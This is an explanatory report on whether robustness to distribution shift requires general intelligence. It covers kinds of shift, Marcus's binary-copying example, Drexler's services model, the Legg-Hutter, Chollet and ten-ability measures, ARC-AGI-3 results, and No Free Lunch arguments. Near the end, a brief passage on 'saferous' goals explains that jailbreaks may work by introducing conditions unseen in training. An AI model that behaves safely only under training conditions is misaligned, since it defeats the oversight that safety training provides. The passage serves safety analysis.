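# Out-of-distribution robustness and general intelligence in machine learning

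## The claim and the terms it uses

Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep working when conditions differ from those of its training. Such a system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Given many X-rays labelled with doctors' diagnoses, for example, it adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its own diagnoses agree with the doctors'. Even if it then does well in tests on new X-rays from the same hospital, it may still do badly at another hospital with a different scanner and sicker patients.

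Some researchers hold that in open-ended fields such as medicine, law and politics, this robustness requires general intelligence, the ability to perform or learn a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Others expect broad training data, built-in structure or careful engineering to be enough. The disagreement is older than today's systems. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) described how large programs failed on problems their builders had not foreseen, and proposed a large store of common-sense knowledge as the solution. Researchers of that decade also began to call a problem "AI-complete" if solving it seemed to require general intelligence. Examples included coping with unexpected circumstances in the real world and machine translation, which language models now do well.

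### Training, testing and shift

In machine learning, a distribution is the pattern of cases a system encounters, that is, which inputs occur, how often each kind occurs, and how the inputs relate to the correct answers. Developers normally draw training and test examples from the same pool. Statisticians call this the IID (independent and identically distributed) assumption, and LessWrong's *Distributional Shifts* explains that it sometimes lets researchers prove that a method generalises well. A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the one the system encounters in use. Cases from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and cases from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

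Let x be the input and y the correct answer. The probability of the pair is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), which is how common the input is times how likely the answer is given that input. It also equals p(y) p(x | y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the main kinds of shift by which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a medical case from its authors' own experience. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It could easily get blood from patients but not from healthy older men, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet without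 learning anything about the disease. Those differences would not help in a clinic, where the sick and the healthy are both older men. (This is not purely covariate shift, because nearly every older man in the sample was sick, so the relation between age and diagnosis was wrong too.) The standard correction weights each training example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. That works only if the training data contain at least some of every kind of case, and here they contained hardly any healthy older men.

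Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, p(y), while the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x | y), stays the same. Suppose a legislator's office uses a classifier to sort letters into support for a bill and opposition to it, and 30% of the training letters were opposed. Then a scandal raises that share to 80%, though each side writes the same way as before. For a letter whose wording is equally common on both sides, the classifier still puts the chance of opposition at 30%, when it is now 80%. The office can correct for this shift without reading the letters. If the classifier catches 90% of opposed letters and wrongly flags 10% of supportive ones, and it now flags 74% of all letters, the true share p solves 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.74, which gives 80%.

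Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and answers. Suppose a program has learned from decided cases which non-compete clauses a court will enforce, and a legislature then bans such clauses. The incoming contracts are worded as before, but many of the right answers have flipped. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) rates this the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, because the learning procedure has no access to the change. A lawyer copes by reading the new statute. A program that could take the current law as part of its input would also cope better, because the relation from facts and statute to outcome may stay the same, leaving only an unfamiliar input to handle. The difficulty of a shift therefore depends partly on what the system can take in, which is one reason to suspect that broad abilities help.

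### A network that copies even numbers

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has used one small example of covariate shift since 1998. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, sets it out with four-digit binary numbers. The task is to copy the input. The learner is a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network with one input unit for each digit, one output unit for each digit, and a layer of units between. All its training examples are even numbers, such as 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, and an even number in binary always ends in 0. Typical results look like this:

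| Test input | Correct copy | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 (even) | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0110 (even) | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 (odd) | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1001 (odd) | 1001 | 1000 |
| 1111 (odd) | 1111 | 1110 |

The network handles even numbers it has never seen but fails on odd ones because of how it is trained. Backpropagation, the usual training method, changes each connection in proportion to the signal passing through it. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so its connections carry no signal and never change. The correct last output digit is also always 0, so the last output unit learns to give 0 for any input. Marcus found that adding hidden layers or hidden units made no difference.

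The rule is to copy the input, for odd numbers as well as even ones. But odd numbers had zero probability in training, so reweighting the training examples cannot help. Those examples fit two rules equally well: copy all four digits, or copy the first three and write 0. People choose the first rule, while the network learns the second. They differ in inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Marcus attributes the difference to people treating the digits as instances of a variable, as in algebra, where f(x) = x holds for every x. In a later interview with Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, he called the two situations interpolation and extrapolation, and said that neural networks are good at the former and poor at the latter.

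Marcus grants that this one problem is easy to patch, and that success depends heavily on how the designer represents the input. For example, a network that applied the same connections at every digit position would learn from the first three digits how to copy the fourth. The fix is built-in structure, and nobody would call the resulting network generally intelligent. Marcus's example is good evidence that fitting the training data does not determine how a network handles other inputs, but it is no evidence that general intelligence is the only solution.

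### What Marcus claimed

Marcus's name for the goal is "robust artificial intelligence": intelligence that people can count on to apply what it knows to a wide range of problems, systematically and reliably, and to carry what it learns from one context to another, as they would expect of an ordinary adult. It need not be superhuman or improve itself. (Reliability is a wider notion than robustness. It also covers consistency, awareness of likely errors and limits on the harm that failures do.)

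Marcus clarifies the term by contrasting it with narrow and "pointillistic" intelligence. Narrow intelligence does a single task very well, such as playing a board game, but may fail if the size of the board changes. Pointillistic intelligence works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. One of Marcus's examples is an image classifier that recognizes school buses but not one tipped on its side on a snowy road. Another is a reading system that correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in a certain Super Bowl, until someone added an irrelevant sentence about a Jeff Dean with jersey number 37.

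Marcus's central claim in the 2020 paper is that a system will never be robust unless it represents and reasons over detailed internal models of the world. He wanted to build such systems as hybrids that combine neural networks with the explicit symbols, stored knowledge and reasoning of older AI. He does not say that robustness requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), and calls robust AI "a modest goal" compared with AGI and a step toward it. The stronger claim that robustness requires AGI comes in mostly through his definition, under which a robust system must handle a wide range of problems and transfer what it learns between contexts as well as an ordinary adult would. A system that met this definition would already have much of what people mean by general intelligence.

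The argument depends on the difference between closed and open-ended domains. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that, in the long run, general methods backed by more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus answered that Sutton's examples, such as games, object classification and speech recognition, are closed, and that open-ended problems, such as interpreting a news story or improvising an air filter aboard Apollo 13, are different. If he is right, a system's success at Go is little evidence of how well it would handle law or politics.

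Marcus's evidence, however, came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and is now out of date. When told that someone had dropped clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, GPT-2 gave their location as "my mom's house". When two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, it gave the total as seventeen. Marcus predicted that systems without proper internal models would always resemble GPT-2. In 2023 *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4, a later model in the series, solved all 15 problems in a set Marcus had used to show the failures of earlier models. Readers objected that the problems had long been public and were probably in the training data, but one reader reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Either GPT-4 had formed adequate internal models through training alone, or those problems never required such models. The first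 explanation would be consistent with Marcus's central claim but would undermine the case for hybrids.

Fixing particular errors does not end the argument. Marcus had offered to bet that a day with GPT-4 would turn up plenty of new failures, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, declined because he expected the same. Pointillistic failures have also continued in models newer than GPT-2. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did clearly better than plain language models, but their scores still differed greatly from one variant to the next. The paper dates from January 2026, so its models are older than those in use at the end of that year.

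### Many narrow services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead takes the service as its basic unit. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, is a collection of services broad enough to cover nearly anything people want done, including the development of new services. Drexler models this on a large organisation. A chemical company gets its organic chemistry, accounting and customer relations from people who learned them separately, because the three fields have little to do with one another, and it would gain very little from having one person know all three.

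Drexler pictures tasks as points in a space and services as tiles that cover regions of it. A new task goes to the nearest suitable tile. If it falls in a gap, a slower and broader service trains a new system to fill the gap, backed by research services that are slower and broader still. Robustness depends heavily on this routing, because the collection of services must detect that a case lies in a gap before it can respond. Drexler suggests that distance in a learned space of tasks could predict how well a service will perform. But this distance measure also comes from training data, so it may fail on unusual cases, just as the services do.

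Drexler rejects the assumption that general intelligence has to take the form of a single agent, but he does not claim that general intelligence is unnecessary. He concludes that a broad, extensible and integrated set of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". The word "narrow" is also hard to apply to translation, one of his examples. The task is tightly bounded, but a translator does it better with deep knowledge of subjects as varied as history, psychology and engineering.

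Some parts of the forecast have held up better than others. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that it left out foundation models, which are large models trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The report had seemed to assume a separate model built from scratch for each task. Drexler's later post, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, keeps the idea that general intelligence is a property of flexible systems of services and applies it to large language models.

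### Three claims in one

"Reliability requires general intelligence" can mean several things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched. A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. The claim then divides into:

- (a) robustness within one field requires general intelligence;
- (b) robustness across many fields requires it;
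- (c) general intelligence brings robustness with it.

General intelligence is necessary for robustness according to claims (a) and (b), and sufficient according to (c). Claim (a) is stronger than (b) and implies it, because a system that is robust in many fields is robust in each. A single narrow system that was robust to the shifts of its own field, as some people say self-driving cars are, would refute (a) but not (b). Claim (b) may be true by definition, since dependable work on unfamiliar cases in medicine, law and politics is already a large part of what "general" means. The substantive question in (b) is Drexler's, whether a bundle of narrow parts could do that work with no general part among them.

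The problem of definitions is worse for (c), because some definitions of general intelligence already include robustness. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026) argued that leading language models had general intelligence because they could hold a conversation and perform at expert level in several domains. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) replied that the term had always meant robust, flexible competence under novelty, which current systems lacked. By the first standard, a model that passes expert examinations but does poorly when the questions change slightly is a counterexample to (c). By the second, that model was never generally intelligent, and no brittle system could ever count against (c). *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also lists out-of-distribution generalisation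 among the things any plausible AGI must have. Testing (c) therefore requires a measure of generality that does not assume robustness. One candidate is François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

To be usable, each of the three claims also has to specify a shift class, the set of changes over which the system is supposed to stay robust. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) includes robustness in its definition of AGI, but always relative to a stated distribution of tasks, and proves that an arbitrarily small change in that distribution can destroy the property. For a model trained on a large share of everything ever written, even the boundary of the training distribution is unclear. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *[Podcast] Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* asks what could fall outside that distribution once it includes every text and every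 abstract recombination of texts. Anyone can declare after a failure that the case must have been out-of-distribution, so a fair test has to specify beforehand which cases count as new.

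## How robustness and generality are measured

After researchers choose a class of distribution shifts, they must also choose how to combine a system's results across it, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two systems. General intelligence is harder to measure because its definitions differ even on which quantities to combine. Some are based on rewards earned in many environments, some on speed of learning, and some on scores across a list of mental abilities.

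### Three measures of robustness

Average accuracy under shift is the mean of a system's accuracy over the conditions in the shift class. Worst-case accuracy is its lowest accuracy in any of those conditions. In a hypothetical example, two models that read chest X-rays are trained on images from one hospital, and the shift class consists of four other hospitals.

| | Home hospital | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Average of the four | Worst of the four |
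|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 90% | 88% | 86% | 56% | 80% | 56% |
| Model B | 86% | 80% | 79% | 78% | 75% | 78% | 75% |

Model A has the better average, but it misreads 44% of the images at hospital 4, where patients would be far better off with model B. The average also depends on the share of patients at each hospital. If half of all patients went to hospital 4 and the other three hospitals shared the rest equally, A's average would fall to 72% and B's only to 77%.

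Worst-case accuracy means little unless the class of shifts is limited, since a sufficiently corrupted image defeats any classifier. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem. Researchers therefore choose small classes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues took a video frame and the frames just before and after it, which look nearly identical to people, and scored each classifier on the frame it handled worst. Another common class contains every image that differs from the original by no more than a tiny amount at each pixel. Testers can't try all of these images, so they search for a damaging one. Because a better search might always find a worse one, the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case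 accuracy.

The main contribution of Taori and colleagues was a third measure. They tested 204 classifiers of photographs in 213 settings and compared each model's accuracy on the standard test with its accuracy under shift. For models trained in the ordinary way, the first number predicted the second almost perfectly on one newly collected set of photographs. A model that does well under shift may therefore just be a better classifier all round. To separate the two, they defined effective robustness as

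ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy under shift. The function β comes from a line fitted to ordinary models and predicts a model's accuracy under shift from its standard accuracy.

Suppose that ordinary X-ray models fall along the invented line β(x) = 1.5x − 57, in percentages. Model A scored 94% at home, so the line predicts 84% elsewhere. It averaged 80%, which makes its effective robustness −4 points. For model B the line predicts 72%, and B averaged 78%, for an effective robustness of +6. Model B holds up better than its ordinary accuracy would lead anyone to expect, even though A still has the higher average. (Taori and colleagues fitted their lines on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, but the subtraction is the same.)

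Effective robustness can also rise while a model becomes less accurate on new data. Suppose B's developers made it by applying a robustness treatment to an ordinary model that scored 92% on in-distribution data and 81% at the new hospitals, exactly on the line. The treatment raised effective robustness from 0 to 6 points but lowered accuracy at the new hospitals by 3 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness, and they found real cases like this one. On one of their video tests, classifiers trained to resist deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for ResNet50 models, a common design, the training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points.

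The right measure depends on the question. A patient at hospital 4 cares about the model's accuracy there, not how it compares with a fitted line. Effective robustness is fairer for testing whether general intelligence brings robustness with it, because more capable models tend to do better on all data, shifted or not. Studies that compare many models sometimes use partial correlations to control for this same tendency. However, effective robustness requires an in-distribution score, which is hard to obtain for language models because their training distribution has no clear boundary.

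### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the broadest formal definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence*. After reviewing what psychologists had written, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed this definition as a formula.

In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and so on. The agent is not told the rules or the goal, and has to work out from the rewards what is worth doing. Almost any game or job fits this scheme. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

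Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that ends at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30.

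Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The weighting comes from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction. They give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Its universal intelligence is very low because it can only play chess, a complex environment with a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. Legg and Hutter also remark that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

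No one can compute the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

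One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows why that dispute matters for robustness. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, any sensible player would say yes again, but in round 13 the questioner shoots anyone who does. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, since the player had seen no sign of the change.

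The thirteenth round is a distribution shift. Adding a hidden switch to a game makes its description longer, and if the switch adds ten bits, the game gets about a thousandth of the weight it would have without the switch. An agent can therefore fail completely after any one such switch and lose almost nothing from its score. These weights seem right to me as an account of what it is reasonable to expect, but only in the sense that nobody could have done better on the evidence. A hospital that has to plan for rare and disastrous changes would want different weights.

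### Chollet's efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of tests, focused on how systems learn. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Two people may speak Portuguese equally well after a year of lessons, but if one of them already spoke Spanish, the other started with less relevant knowledge and learned more during the year.

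Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test cases go beyond the cases the system was trained on. Priors are the information built into the system before training, and experience is the information it receives during training.

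The same paper ranks systems by how far they generalise. Local generalisation means handling new cases from a known distribution, as an image classifier does with new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling a wide family of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A car that could drive itself on any road would have it. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered, and humans were the only example Chollet was sure of. Chollet also calls local generalisation "robustness", but robustness as this report uses the word starts roughly where Chollet's local level ends.

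### Ten abilities out of a hundred

A third approach draws on human intelligence testing. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence based on a century of test results.

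| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's 57% was still the newest score on the website of Hendrycks and colleagues in August 2026, although OpenAI had released several stronger models by then. The definition describes kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a model on fresh examples, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

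The equal weights have drawn the most criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system that cannot store new memories can compensate with points for speed, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten marks together, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because at least one of its marks is zero.

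### ARC-AGI-3 and the fast rise in scores

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest thing to a practical test of Chollet's idea. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left out the cultural knowledge that a model would normally rely on. They tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions they need.

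The best models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, and the top scores rose rapidly over about the next six months. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that Chollet said at the release that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | |
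| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | |

The spring figure comes from ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and the summer figure from TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores. The November scores on the standard setup come from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

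The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. With reasoning effort turned off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard one. A low score on the standard setup could therefore reflect poor note-keeping rather than trouble learning the games.

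Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some outside researchers concluded the record owed more to optimisation than to general intelligence. But the adapted setup cannot be the whole explanation, because scores on the standard setup also rose from under 1% to 62.7% between spring and September. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. Within these games, the models became much better at learning something new.

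The rise was probably so sudden partly because of how such tests are designed. Taori and colleagues saw a similar jump on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because one classifier got them wrong. Models weaker than that classifier scored close to chance, while the scores of stronger models rose steeply. ARC Prize did not select its games that way, but it designs each new version to go beyond what current models can do. When a test is slightly too hard for the best systems, a moderate improvement in ability can raise scores sharply.

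Preparing for a test's format also helps. ARC Prize also runs a contest for programs that work offline, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry for ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a general-purpose model, Inkling 2 Small, at 81.7% on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, but at 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The model's success with one kind of novel puzzle carried over poorly to another. The contest result suggests that developers can engineer a good part of the missing ability when they know the format.

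The test also leaves out much of the denominator in Chollet's definition, because it counts the actions a model takes within a game but not the vast experience the model brings from training, which may include many other games. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and for this reason ARC Prize says it does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI. Others did, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) observed that neither man named a definition or a test.

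### What follows for the claim

Under both Chollet's definition of intelligence and Legg and Hutter's, the claim that robustness requires general intelligence is partly true by definition. Chollet's measure has generalisation difficulty in the numerator, so a system that copes well with unfamiliar cases after little practice is intelligent to that extent, regardless of its other abilities. Legg and Hutter's agent knows nothing about each environment at the start, so it must adapt to score well.

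The ten-ability definition does not settle whether systems with higher total scores are also more robust. Only one of the ten abilities, on-the-spot reasoning, deals directly with novel problems, and a system with none of it could still score 90%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related point that breadth, in this definition, means coverage of different domains and does not include out-of-distribution generalisation.

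The second consequence is that none of these measures guarantees good worst-case performance. Universal intelligence is a weighted sum, Chollet's measure averages over tasks, and the ten-ability score is a mean, so a system can score high on any of them and still fail completely at some tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) want to replace talk of intelligence with generality across tasks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, they show that two systems with equal averages can still be very different, since one may fail only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones.

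Such systems also respond differently to distribution shift. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of tasks are easy and 40% are hard. One system solves every easy task and half the hard ones, and another solves 80% of each, so both average 80%. If the share of hard tasks then doubles to 80%, the first system's average falls to 60% while the second's stays at 80%.

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality by how tightly a system's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. Their formula awkwardly rates a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 as less general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, because the more capable system's successes are more widely spread.

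A system can also be robust without being general. A pocket calculator correctly answers any sum that fits on its display, including sums nobody has entered before. Its worst-case performance over that class is excellent, but it can do nothing else. Whether a comparable system could exist in medicine or law depends on whether someone can define the shift class there as clearly.

### The objection that intelligence has no single scale

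All three definitions reduce intelligence to one number. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any such number is arbitrary. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments, but they see no principled way to list or weight all possible goals and environments. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give it a very different score. Human performance is not a neutral standard either, because evolution has made people good at some tasks and hopeless at others.

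People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists since Charles Spearman have called the common factor g, for general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a correlation found in one species need not hold for machines that work differently. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, weak at others, and prone to mistakes few people would make.

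In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. On one of the benchmark's games, no leading model got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's own setup.

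Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one test does not show broad ability. Their conclusion weakens Marcus's use of odd mistakes as evidence against the intelligence of neural networks, but the mistakes are still just as harmful. Misreading an X-ray can hurt a patient even if the model is intelligent in some unfamiliar way. If strange failures are normal even in very capable systems, then general intelligence does not guarantee robustness.

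The objection also affects the claim that robustness requires general intelligence, because without a single scale there is no level of intelligence that a system must reach before it becomes reliable. Anyone making the claim would have to name the specific abilities needed in a given field, such as learning a newly passed statute in law or remembering what happened to a patient last month in medicine.

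## Why no learner is robust to every change

No system can be robust to every possible shift. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others proved the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that a learner that beats chance in some possible worlds must do worse than chance in others. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that needs only a counting argument.

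### Nineteen inputs, three examples

Suppose a rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner sees that the rule maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11, and must predict where it maps 0.

Each of the 16 unseen inputs could go to any of 19 numbers, so 19^16 rules, or about 288 quintillion, fit the examples. Once the answer for 0 is fixed, the other 15 unseen inputs are still free, so 19^15 of these rules, or one nineteenth, send 0 to any given number. The examples eliminate a huge number of rules without making any answer for 0 more common than the others.

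Most people would guess f₁(x) = x. But consider

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where the result is the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ fits the examples perfectly, and it sends 0 to 9.

Choosing a small family of rules protects against overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the examples, but a family's size doesn't show whether it contains the true rule. A statistician might reject f₂ because it is a cubic, since there are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less here, enough to fit three points by accident, and only 361 straight lines. But f₂ also belongs to a family of 361, the rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The preference for straight lines is an inductive bias, which the learner had before seeing any data.

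### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues show by the same counting argument that past success with straight lines doesn't justify preferring them. Suppose a learner has met a thousand such problems, saw the complete rule each time, and found that it was always f(x) = x. Predicting the rule in problem 1,001 is still a question about an unseen input. There are 19^19 possible rules for that problem, and the history can continue in equally many ways with each of them.

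The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule, in a world where the right answer is always f(x) = x. The creatures face one input a day, and those that answer wrongly die. After three days, all the survivors have answered correctly on the inputs 4, 8 and 11. But if the original population contained every rule equally often, 18 out of every 19 survivors still die when they face a new input on the fourth day. Selection improves the survivors' chances on new inputs only if some rules were more common at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was true of real evolution, because random rearrangements of molecules produce simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

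David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past. Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, calls the No Free Lunch theorem a radicalised version of Hume's argument. This problem applies to doctors and lawyers as much as to machines.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object to giving every rule equal weight, because treating all possible worlds as equally likely already amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They reject the popular conclusion that all learning algorithms are equally good, but they accept that any method that goes from data alone to predictions must have an inductive bias. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that saying the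 real world is not uniform doesn't help unless one also says how, because every algorithm again does equally well when averaged over all the ways the world might be non-uniform.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a learner that prefers simple patterns should do well in many fields, because real datasets can be compressed a great deal while nearly all random ones cannot. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks learned them well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error rates.

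Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute these results, but they object that the thousand-problem example also applies to an argument from past success. The objection is philosophically sound but matters less in practice, because anyone who crosses a bridge or takes a medicine relies on past success in the same way. Goldblum and colleagues also weaken a common argument for specialised systems, which is that the No Free Lunch theorem shows each field needs its own learner. The theorem applies equally to all learners, so it gives no reason to prefer specialists to generalists.

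### Robust to which changes?

Distribution shift makes the choice of bias more important because it can bring inputs that training never covered. Even if Marcus's digit-copying network had trained on all eight even four-digit binary numbers, each of the eight odd ones could still have had any of 16 outputs. That means 16^8 rules, or about 4.3 billion, would have fitted the training data. A bias towards copying helps with odd numbers only if the task is to copy them too.

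No system, however intelligent, is robust to every change. Whatever answer it gives in an unfamiliar case, some possible change would make that answer wrong. If nothing the system can observe reveals the change, as in Legg and Hutter's game with the $10 notes, it cannot adapt. General intelligence could therefore mean, at most, robustness to changes that affect what the system observes or that follow patterns its bias favours.

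Ebtekar and colleagues describe a version of this problem in AI safety. Suppose some condition E holds throughout training and stops holding once people start using the system. Define "saferous" as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training was also saferous, so the training examples fit both goals equally well. They suggest that most known tricks for getting language models to ignore their safety training work by introducing such a condition.

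### Solomonoff induction

If some bias is unavoidable, which one should a general learner have? Ebtekar and colleagues start from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and from which Legg and Hutter took the weights in their measure of intelligence. The learner treats every computer program as a possible source of the data and gives a program n bits long a starting weight of 2^(−n). It predicts with a weighted average of the programs' predictions. After each observation, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to that observation.

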